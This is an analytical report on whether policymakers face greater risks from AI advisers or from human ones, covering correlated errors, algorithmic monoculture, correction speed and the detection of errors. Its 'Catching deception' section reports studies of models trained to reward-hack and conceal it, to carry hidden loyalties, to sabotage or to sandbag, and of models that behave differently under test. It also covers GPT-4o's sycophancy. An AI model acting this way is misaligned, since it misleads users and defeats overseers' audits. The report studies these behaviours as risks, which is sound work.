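For example, suppose that all advisers, human and AI, rely on the same faulty data, which causes a typical error of 100 beds. Each adviser also makes an independent error, typically 173 beds for a human expert and 50 for an AI. The error correlation is then 0.25 between the experts and 0.8 between the AI advisers. But a single expert is typically wrong by 200 beds and a single AI adviser by only 112, while the average of a large group of either is wrong by about 100. A high correlation shows that there is little to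 gain from adding advisers of the same kind, but it doesn't show that their advice is worse.

Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations between human experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The average correlation was 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast how many pages *Time* magazine would sell. Agreement does not by itself prove that experts share errors, since they will also agree when they both know the answer. Economists' recession forecasts are clearer evidence of shared error. The private forecasts that An and colleagues studied were averages, so the economists' independent errors should largely have cancelled out, yet they missed almost every recession the year before it happened. Some recessions begin with shocks that nobody could have foreseen, and an AI adviser would probably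 have missed those too.

Human institutions can also fail together when the stakes are high. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no weapons stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

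Several agencies contributed to the estimate, but they relied on much of the same evidence. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose story was false. The agencies' agreement on that point was therefore little stronger as evidence than one adviser's opinion. Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, analysts across the agencies also tended to assume that missing evidence was a sign of concealment.

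Some officials disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which had its own specialists in uranium enrichment, doubted that Iraq had bought a set of aluminium tubes for enrichment. These dissents show the value of an adviser with different knowledge, though they didn't change the estimate's main conclusions. The claims about chemical and biological weapons went largely unchallenged.

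Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis failed for similar reasons. Investors in mortgage securities relied mainly on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. The agencies were separate companies, but they used similar models and data from decades in which American house prices had never fallen sharply nationwide. Issuers also paid for the ratings, which gave all three agencies a reason to be generous. A top rating from a second agency therefore added much less reassurance than it seemed to.

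The agencies had themselves underestimated the correlation between mortgage defaults. A security backed by 1,000 mortgages looks safe if borrowers default for unrelated reasons, but a fall in house prices can put many of them in trouble at once. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,000 mortgages provide no more diversification than ten independent ones, by the same formula as for advisers.

We remember Iraq and the credit ratings because they were disasters, so they can't show how often human institutions fail together, but they do show that separate offices and rival companies don't guarantee independent advice. The agencies shared evidence, methods and incentives, much as AI developers share training data, techniques and customers. A human institution can sometimes get independent evidence by recruiting its own source or hiring a specialist, whereas a ministry that buys a second AI system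 usually can't tell how much of its training data differs from the first system's.

### Do AI models repeat human mistakes?

If AI systems learned their biases from people, the minister's panel may fail on the same questions as the AI adviser. To look for evidence of this, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared how far the models and the Metaculus community leaned towards yes on each. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the models' leanings and the community's had a correlation of 0.87. Few people had access to such models by then, so Spiro infers that the models picked up existing human biases from their training data.

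This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is weak. The correlation is based on only five subjects and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). It also depends heavily on technology, where the figures for people and models were almost identical but came from only 16 earlier questions. Without technology, the correlation calculated from Spiro's published figures falls to about 0.55. The outcomes are also part of both measures here, so a run of surprising events in one subject would make people and models look biased in the same direction. After ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, but with only 60 questions, the change could easily be due to chance.

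Spiro also tested whether errors had spread from models to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Between late October 2022 and early February 2023, community forecasts tended to move towards the answers that the three models later gave, but people and models could both have been moving towards the truth. After Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome, the community had moved only about 2% of the way towards the models' answers (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%).

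That result is compatible with no influence, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. It covered only the first few months after ChatGPT's release, when the three models whose answers Spiro used did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy an AI system, since their combined Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models (lower is better). The test therefore provides little evidence about how a much better model would influence a busy official who consults it today.

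Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and those of GPT-5 models on ForecastBench. This figure is hard to trust because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% to every question would give. That suggests a problem with the data or with how the researchers matched forecasts to outcomes. Copying could also raise the correlation, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models may find human forecasts in their training data or search results.

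Byun and Wilder's other test looks more informative. People and models predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.22. When the researchers prompted the model to reason in a contrarian way, the correlation fell to −0.34, but the model's predictions became less accurate. Even with the ordinary prompt, its average squared error was nearly three times that of the human forecasts. If the correlation were as low for outbreaks, and the AI system were about as accurate as the panel, the minister would probably learn more from the panel and one AI system than from two AI systems.

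## Do wider reach and greater speed make the same mistake worse?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 institutions, such as ministries, hospitals and banks, each has a 1% chance of making a serious error in any given year. If each has its own adviser and the advisers err independently, about ten institutions make a serious error each year. If they all follow one shared adviser, all 1,000 err together in one year out of 100 on average, and none errs in the other 99. The expected number of errors is ten a year in both cases (1,000 × 1%).

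With separate advisers, the yearly total stays fairly close to ten, and the chance of more than 30 errors is below one in a million, so society can prepare for them. Neighbouring hospitals can take the patients if ten hospitals close the wrong wards, but if 1,000 do so at once, there are no neighbours to help. The table shows how the comparison depends on the way harm builds up.

| How errors cause harm | Separate advisers | One shared adviser |
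|---|---|---|
| Each error does one unit of harm | 10 units a year | 10 units a year |
| Harm is the square of the number of errors | 110 units a year | 10,000 units a year |
| Disaster if more than 100 institutions err | almost no chance | 1% chance a year |
| Disaster if any institution errs | over 99.9% chance a year | 1% chance a year |

If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, the shared adviser would have to err about 90 times less often than the separate advisers to do no more harm. Sharing an adviser is therefore much worse when society can absorb ten failures but not a thousand.

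If a single failure anywhere is enough for catastrophe, separate advisers are far worse than a shared one. This might be true of laboratories that handle an engineered virus, or of officers who must judge whether a missile warning is real, as Stanislav Petrov did in the Soviet Union in 1983. Each of 1,000 separate advisers would need a yearly error rate of about 0.001% to bring the total yearly risk down to 1%. A shared adviser with a yearly error rate of 1% would still be unsafe, with a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century.

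Most real arrangements lie between a single shared adviser and 1,000 independent panels. If ten independent advisers served 100 institutions each, the chance of any error in a year would be 9.6%, and the chance that more than 100 institutions would err together would be 0.4%. Human advisers also share evidence and training, so 1,000 human panels would never be as independent as the example assumes.

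### When one mistaken decision is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines cases in which any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everyone. Suppose five laboratories have each found a way to make a flu virus spread more easily, and each must decide whether to publish the method. All five want what is best for the world. Publication would do one unit of net harm, but each laboratory's estimate of the effect contains a random error with a standard deviation of one unit.

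Each laboratory then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is 58%, and with twenty laboratories it would be 97%. This *unilateralist's curse* can arise even if every laboratory is careful and competent, because the one that most overestimates the value of publication decides the outcome.

If all five followed a single adviser as accurate as one laboratory, the chance of publication would fall from 58% to 16%. Averaging their five independent estimates and acting only on the average would reduce it further, to 1.3%. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.6, roughly the level among the economists in the previous section, the chance would be 11%, and most of the advantage over the single adviser would disappear.

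The laboratories therefore do best if they keep their own advisers but decide together. Bostrom and his co-authors similarly propose that people in this position give weight to the rest of the group's views instead of acting on their own judgement alone. The problem also arises in reverse when any member can block a plan. If a useful vaccine trial needs approval from all five laboratories, one mistaken objection is enough to stop it.

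### Competing firms and a shared algorithm

In many other cases, competing institutions choose their own advisers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models a simple version in which two firms each hire one person, in a random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one available to both. The main result, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains, is that both firms may rationally choose the shared algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if each used its own.

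For example, suppose three people apply, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm's own algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The shared algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Every algorithm puts the two ordinary applicants in random order, and each firm hires the highest-ranked person still available. A firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant is as follows.

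| The firm's choice | Other firm uses its own algorithm | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own algorithm | 44% | 40.5% |
| The shared algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other does. But the chance that either hires her is 85% if both use it and 88% if each uses its own. When the shared algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas the second firm might still notice her if it used its own. That chance is highest, at 91%, when only one firm uses the shared algorithm, but the other firm would then gain by switching to it.

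Hedden and Raghavan also describe a model by Peng and Garg in which the advantage of variety can be much larger. Many firms score the same applicants with independent, equally accurate algorithms. If extreme scoring errors are rare enough, it becomes almost certain, as the number of firms grows, that only the best applicants get jobs. If extreme errors are common, variety has the opposite effect. An applicant needs only one high score, and with enough firms, almost every applicant will be badly overrated by at least one of them, so in the limit a weak applicant is as likely to get a job as a strong one.

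### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan helped start the worry about monoculture, but he and Hedden now think critics have exaggerated it. Critics often object that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it ranks badly will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the number of algorithms, so the same number of people will miss out either way. Someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the top candidate has already taken a job.

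They concede that diverse algorithms make better use of information when the shared algorithm is no more accurate than each of the others. They give three reasons not to overstate this advantage. The models assume that separate decision-makers err independently, which neither people nor algorithms do. Competition also limits the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good applicants others have overlooked. Finally, when firms choose freely whether to share an algorithm, the result is at least half as good as the best possible one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a hiring market with advice, where monoculture seems not to "pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

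Their last reply is that a single system could combine the diverse algorithms. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 applicants whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1, while each firm's estimate of an applicant had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates, because every decision then drew on all the information. They did almost as well when each relied on its own estimate, and somewhat worse when all used a single estimate without averaging.

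Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may not be practical. One firm might use personality tests and another social media, and nobody may find it worthwhile to collect both for a central system. The combined system also needs a variety of algorithms to draw on, and it will soon have few if firms stop building their own because the average is better.

### How much of this applies to policy advice?

The reply about jobs does not apply to policy. When one applicant misses a job, another gets it, but if forty ministries wrongly keep their schools open, other countries do not gain what those forty lose. The danger may therefore be the total harm as well as who suffers it.

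These models also measure success by the total or average quality of the people hired. This is like the first row of the table of harms, where sharing by itself makes no difference. A guarantee of at least half the best possible result may be tolerable for a labour market, though it provides little reassurance about a health system that can survive scattered failures but not simultaneous ones.

Competition is probably a weaker safeguard in government, too. A bank can make money by spotting a risk its rivals have missed, but a ministry that pays for its own survey of infections bears the whole cost while every other ministry can read the results. Officials may also feel safer making the same mistake as everyone else. Shulman hoped AI advice would protect them from blame, but that protection also gives them a reason to choose the adviser everyone else uses.

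The idea of combining several systems transfers better. The minister could ask five AI systems and her panel for estimates, then average them. How much this helps depends on why the systems err. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by chance variation in training from errors caused by the data. Training the same kind of model again on the same data can produce one that avoids a chance error, but if the data contain no example of the relevant case, every model trained on them may get it wrong.

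Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a standard drug dangerous. A random set of 1,000 patient records has a 37% chance of including no such patient. If it includes none, ten models trained on those records all lack evidence of this danger. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, only more data can reliably reduce the chance that all the models fail. A new virus is particularly hard because nobody, including the minister's epidemiologists, has the missing data yet.

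Hedden and Raghavan's perhaps most compelling objection, in their view, is that a shared adviser may stop people from learning. In another simulation, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each took the one with the better record so far. If the better option had a few unlucky results early on, people could abandon it and never find out that it was better. This happened more often when everyone saw the same results than when separate groups saw only their own, because different groups tended to try different options.

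Similarly, if every ministry closes its schools on the same advice, nobody observes what would have happened in a comparable country that left them open. The AI adviser could deliberately recommend different policies in different places, and Hedden and Raghavan note that well-known algorithms can balance such experiments against immediate results. But they doubt that users would accept this, since few people want a worse recommendation for the sake of future customers. A minister would find it even harder to justify such an experiment to parents in the city where it was run.

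### Who supplies governments with AI?

Officials already use AI systems in work that shapes policy. In Britain, the New Statesman (2026) reported from interviews with officials that an act of parliament included text written by a language model. Civil servants also use such models to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings, so a minister may depend on one without using it directly.

Much of this technology comes from a few foreign companies. In November 2026, it emerged that ten of the eleven AI tools used by the UK Cabinet Office rely on models from American firms. An earlier report, *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, archived by News Sniffer, covered three government tools, Consult, Lex and Parlex, that use OpenAI's models. It quoted critics who wanted the government to keep public records of the tools' mistakes.

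These figures show dependence on American suppliers, but they don't show that all the tools would make the same mistake. Ten tools could use ten different models, or the same model for ten different jobs. An error in sorting responses to a public consultation need not affect the forecast in a minister's briefing. But models from different companies share many errors, so having more suppliers would not prove that the advice was diverse.

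There is better evidence about what happens when a shared supplier stops working. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, affected the Home Office, the tax authority, the benefits department and the driver licensing agency. A minister confirmed this in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025). AWS restored all its services that evening, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Digital Service* (2025). Everyone could see that something was wrong. If one model had given all four departments the same bad advice, they might have kept following it for months.

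*Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports an estimate by Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee, that AWS and Microsoft supply as much as 80% of the government's cloud services. Officials do not know the exact share. Onwurah also worries that Washington could order American firms to withdraw their services, citing White House decisions to block Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain.

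According to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026), the government's science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, want Britain to keep its access to the most advanced systems while exploring a publicly governed model of its own. This would be a partial remedy, because a British model would be useful if a foreign supplier withdrew, and a second opinion from it might expose some mistakes. If every department replaced its American tools with the same British model, however, the government would depend less on foreign firms, but its errors might become more alike.

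### Four days or twenty years

The harm from bad advice also depends on how long people continue to follow it. A rough estimate is

total harm = people exposed each day × average harm per person per day × days until correction

OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. Even if the withdrawal took another day, the update was in general use for only about four days.

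Bad medical advice can last for decades, as it did when many doctors and childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) combined the published studies and concluded that by 1970 there was already enough evidence to show that this was probably dangerous. Britain's national campaign to put babies on their backs did not begin until 1991. The paper estimated that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in Britain alone.

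If an AI error lasts four days and a human one lasts 21 years, the AI error must reach about 1,900 times as many people each day to produce the same total exposure. Flattery is also much less dangerous to most people than an unsafe sleeping position is to a baby. In this comparison, faster correction more than makes up for wider reach.

Infant sleep is an extreme example, but doctors have had to abandon many other established practices. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found that it was worse or no better than an alternative, and 138 supported it. Researchers have more reason to test practices they doubt, so this 40% reversal rate can't be applied to medicine as a whole. But the reversals show that a whole profession can follow mistaken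 advice that nobody promptly withdraws.

The GPT-4o case was also unusually favourable to AI, because the flattery was blatant, many users noticed it at once, and OpenAI still had the previous version. The company could withdraw the flattering version in days, but the underlying tendency still appeared in Parikh's 2026 tests. Years after the first warnings about sycophancy, developers have still not fully removed it.

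A bad release can also cause lasting damage in a short time. If someone left a job or stopped taking medicine because a chatbot approved, restoring the old model does not reverse the consequences. The formula leaves out this later harm unless the average harm per day of exposure includes it.

Developers could expose fewer people to a fault by releasing changes gradually. Suppose an adviser has 100 million daily users and the developer takes four days to notice a fault. A full release would cause 400 million user-days of exposure. If the developer instead starts with 1% of users, and takes twice as long to notice the fault because fewer people see it, the total is only 8 million. But gradual release works only if the developer can recognise the fault in the smaller group. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users before its full release, and the results suggested that people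 liked it.

Human institutions get some of this protection without planning it. New medical advice spreads slowly because doctors read different journals, meet at conferences and wait to see what their colleagues do. Many patients therefore escape the advice if it is wrong, though many also wait years to benefit if it is right.

### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose the AI system's recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, and following a wrong recommendation would do 100 units of harm. If a day's review would catch half of these errors, it would prevent 5 units of harm on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 100). But there is a 90% chance that the recommendation is right and the review only delays a useful measure. The review is worthwhile if a day's delay in acting on good advice does less than about 5.6 units of harm (5 ÷ 0.9).

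Delaying approval of a ten-year hospital building programme by a day does almost no harm, so a review is easy to justify. The same delay can do much more harm in an outbreak. If cases double every three days, waiting a week leaves about five times as many.

Financial markets are an extreme example of how little time people may have for review. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint report that the two US market regulators published that September, a large investment firm had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

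Other automated traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The firm's program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, which combined automated and manual trading, had taken more than five hours.

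The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Some shares continued to trade at absurd prices, as low as one cent or as high as $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. People had chosen the program's rule, but the program ran too fast for them to reconsider it. The safeguard was also automatic, so the case supports automatic limits as well as human review.

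The trading programs acted without human approval for each sale, so they are an example of delegation rather than advice. An AI adviser is slower by design when its user must approve each decision. That protection weakens if approval becomes a formality, and a ministry or bank may come under pressure to let that happen if its rivals act as soon as they receive a recommendation.

The minister does not have to act as soon as the AI system gives its advice. Suppose her panel takes seven days to reach a recommendation and the AI system takes an hour. She could spend two days having people check the system's reasoning and still act five days earlier than if she had waited for the panel. With cases doubling every three days, there would be about a third as many cases when she acted as there would be after the panel's seven days. She could also close the schools for three days while the panel worked,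 then reopen them if it found a mistake.

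## Are AI failures easier or harder to detect than human ones?

Two days of checking help the minister only if her staff can recognise a mistake. AI systems are easier to check than people for some kinds of failure and harder for others. A single wrong figure, such as a forecast of 600 hospital beds when the case reports support 900, can show up in one document. A systematic bias, such as years of otherwise reasonable advice that slightly favours one hospital company, shows up only across many cases. An adviser may also deliberately conceal a better answer, and a competent deceiver tries to leave no evidence.

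### Spotting a wrong answer

People are fairly good at guessing where other people will go wrong. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe that human errors tend to cluster at the edges of someone's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, and may well admit to not knowing calculus. Organisations have built safeguards around such patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired dealers make mistakes, and surgical teams count their instruments. Schneier and Sanders say that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

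Suppose a report contains 100 figures, five of them wrong, and the minister's staff have time to check 20. If a human epidemiologist wrote it, all five errors may be among the 20 figures on contact between schoolchildren, a subject she rarely studies. Staff who know her background can check those 20 and find every error. If an AI system wrote the report and its errors are scattered at random, staff who check 20 figures will find one error on average and have a 32% chance of finding none.

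Schneier and Sanders offer examples instead of measurements, and models have improved a lot since they wrote. AI errors are probably less random than they suggest. Jo and colleagues' reanalysis suggested that models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so their mistakes cluster, though perhaps not where a person would expect. Strange errors can also be easy to catch, such as a recipe that puts glue on pizza. A plausible error is more dangerous to the minister, such as an incubation period that is two days too long in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

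Fluent writing makes that kind of error harder to notice. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). The finding is about how people judge one another, so it doesn't directly show how they read a chatbot. But if readers become suspicious mainly because of muddle and hesitation, they will rarely suspect a polished paragraph. A human analyst who is out of her depth often hands in a late or vague draft, whereas the chatbots that the Open Data Institute tested attempted every question.

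Staff can test an AI system by asking it the same question 50 times in slightly different words, which few human experts would tolerate. If the answers range from 300 beds to 900, the minister knows not to rely on any of them. Consistent answers are less informative, since copies of one model share most of their errors, and a second model used as a reviewer may share many of them too. Asking a model to double-check its work helps somewhat, but Schneier and Sanders warn that it may give a plausible explanation for a ridiculous answer.

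### Finding a lean

The best case for AI being easier to check comes from discrimination law. An employer who rejects a woman can usually give a reason other than her sex, and may sincerely believe it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. Although nobody can work out what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code, an investigator with access can run it to test whether it would have chosen a particular candidate if one characteristic had been different, for example if someone who dropped out of high school had had a diploma. Recruiters can't reliably answer that question about themselves, and they have little to report when they read CVs so quickly. An eye-tracking study cited in the paper found that they spent an average of six seconds on each one.

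The ministry could run a *counterfactual test* if it suspected that its AI adviser favoured hospitals run by company A. It would take 1,000 past funding applications and make two copies of each, identical except that one names company A as the operator and the other names company B. The AI adviser would then assess all 2,000 copies.

| Recommendation | Applications |
|---|---|
| Fund both copies | 370 |
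| Fund only the copy that names A | 90 |
| Fund only the copy that names B | 30 |
| Fund neither copy | 510 |

The adviser recommends funding for 46% of the copies that name A and 40% of those that name B. The name changes the recommendation in 120 cases, 90 in favor of A and 30 in favor of B. If the adviser had no systematic preference, about 60 would favor each name, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in ten million tests.

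The same test would hardly work on a panel that assesses 20 applications a year. A bias of six percentage points would change about one of its decisions, and nobody could tell that decision from an ordinary judgement call. Its members would also recognise an application they had already seen under another name. Researchers do run counterfactual tests on people by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. These can show that employers in general discriminate, but they provide much less evidence about any one employer. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that has hired ten people in five years for a job with 20 plausibly relevant qualifications. With so few cases, investigators can't establish whether it passed over someone equally qualified.

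AI has less of an advantage where people make thousands of recorded decisions. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical measure of whether decisions of either kind favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended. A bank could apply it to its loan officers as well as its software if it had recorded the information they had about each applicant.

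Counterfactual tests reveal only the influence of details that someone thinks to change. Removing a detail from the files may not remove its influence, because the adviser can often infer it from other information, such as a hospital's operator from its address. Swapping names also won't reveal that the adviser recommends too many beds for every hospital. To detect that error, the ministry would need to know how many beds the hospitals turned out to need.

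Kleinberg and colleagues make their case on the condition that rules require organisations to store an algorithm and its training data and let investigators examine them. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. A developer that replaces its models every few months may have withdrawn the one that gave last year's advice, and then nobody can rerun the old cases. Kleinberg and colleagues also had fairly simple prediction algorithms in mind, whose designers choose an explicit target, such as a salesperson's future revenue. A general-purpose chatbot has no such target for allocating hospital funds, and developers seldom release all the data they train it on. A customer can still show that the chatbot's advice is biased, but will find it much harder to learn why.

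### Catching deception

Most people are poor judges of whether someone is lying to them. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, and even the best individual score, about 75%, was no higher than luck would produce.

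Experiments of this kind generally use equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. Lies are presumably much rarer in the minister's office. If ten of every 1,000 statements she heard were lies, and she judged as well as the participants did, she would catch about five lies and wrongly suspect about 386 true statements, so almost 99% of her suspicions would be mistaken.

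Participants in these experiments had to decide in real time without any aids, whereas professional investigators can use documents, bank records and informants. But a skilled deceiver can still evade investigators for years. Ana Montes, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, was secretly working for Cuba when she joined the agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, but the security officer who interviewed her took the matter no further. Her advice reached senior officials during the 16 years before the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

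Researchers can give a model a hidden objective and test whether others detect it, which they can't do with a human analyst. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such exercise. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers roughly as a human rater would. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 flaws in such reward models, including one that gave any recipe a higher score if it contained chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that the flaws were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then tended to exploit the other five too, which suggests that it had learned to aim for high scores in general. The researchers also trained it not to admit this. When someone asked why it had added chocolate to a sushi recipe, it answered vaguely that chocolate gave depth of flavour.

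Four teams who did not know how the model had been trained then investigated it, and three found the hidden objective. In the most successful team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the training documents that described the flaws. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, partly because a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents. Still, the minister's staff are customers, so they would also lack the training data, and unlike the teams, they would not know that something was wrong with the model.

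Later work has tried to automate these audits. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator solved the same exercise 13% of the time, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

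The largest test so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Several of these behaviours would matter in an adviser, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, or scepticism about AI regulation when the user asks about specific legislation. An AI auditor found the hidden behaviour in an average of 22% to 51% of attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

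The auditor reliably found flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation. Behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances were harder to find. In one group of models, the auditor discovered the opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 15 of 16 with the best additional tools. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that auditors should try their tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

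These success rates probably overstate, in some ways, how well audits would work in practice. The auditor knew that every model was hiding something, and it could make ten guesses and succeed if any was right. A ministry that received ten accusations against its adviser, at most one of them true, would not know which, if any, to believe. Artificially planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training. On the other hand, the auditor was a small model, and a more capable one might do better. Audits also assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as in normal use, but models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors could not reliably identify models that were concealing their abilities.

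Developers can estimate how often their audits of AI models fail, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had no such estimate for its own screening because it could not know how many spies it had missed. Human deception, however, usually leaves traces outside the advice itself. Ana Montes, an agency analyst who spied for Cuba, received coded messages by shortwave radio and met her handlers in restaurants. A model with a covert loyalty does not need to contact a handler, so investigators have only the model, its training records and what it has written.

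### Is AI held to a double standard?

One response to this is to make advisers explain themselves. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a later experiment in which people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

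People also overestimate how well they understand one another's decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked online participants to rate their understanding of how a person or an algorithm makes a decision, from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). Half first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision | Person, without explaining | Algorithm, without explaining | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
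|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

At first, participants thought people were much easier to understand than algorithms. After they tried to explain how a judge, recruiter or radiologist decides, the difference shrank by more than half in each case. Bonezzi and colleagues think participants had imagined how they would decide themselves and assumed that another person would do the same.

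In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and three co-authors use evidence of human opacity to argue that regulators may be holding AI to an unrealistically high standard. An official can justify a decision by citing her beliefs and aims, without producing a map of her brain. Zerilli and his co-authors think that a similar explanation should be enough for an AI system, and is usually more useful than an account of its internal machinery. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning like this:

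1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So that concern is mistaken.

Peters objects to the claim that AI systems and people are equally opaque. When a person gives a reason, she often commits herself to acting on it. An epidemiologist who says she would recommend closing schools once a tenth of hospital beds were full will feel some pressure to do so when that happens, and her colleagues can hold her to it. Her explanation makes her more predictable even if she invented it after the fact. Peters argues that AI explanations lack this effect. He was writing about explanations from separate programs that approximate a system's behaviour. Such a program might report "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu" when the system had reached its diagnosis in some other way. A chatbot's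 explanation stays in the conversation and can influence its later answers, but a new conversation may start without it.

Peters claims only that people are *sometimes* more transparent, which is enough to refute the first premise as a general rule. The premise is more plausible when someone can test the explanation. If an AI adviser attributes its recommendation to crowded hospitals, the ministry's staff can change the file to show half-empty hospitals and see whether the adviser still recommends closure. They can ask the epidemiologist the same hypothetical question, but they have to take her word for what she would do.

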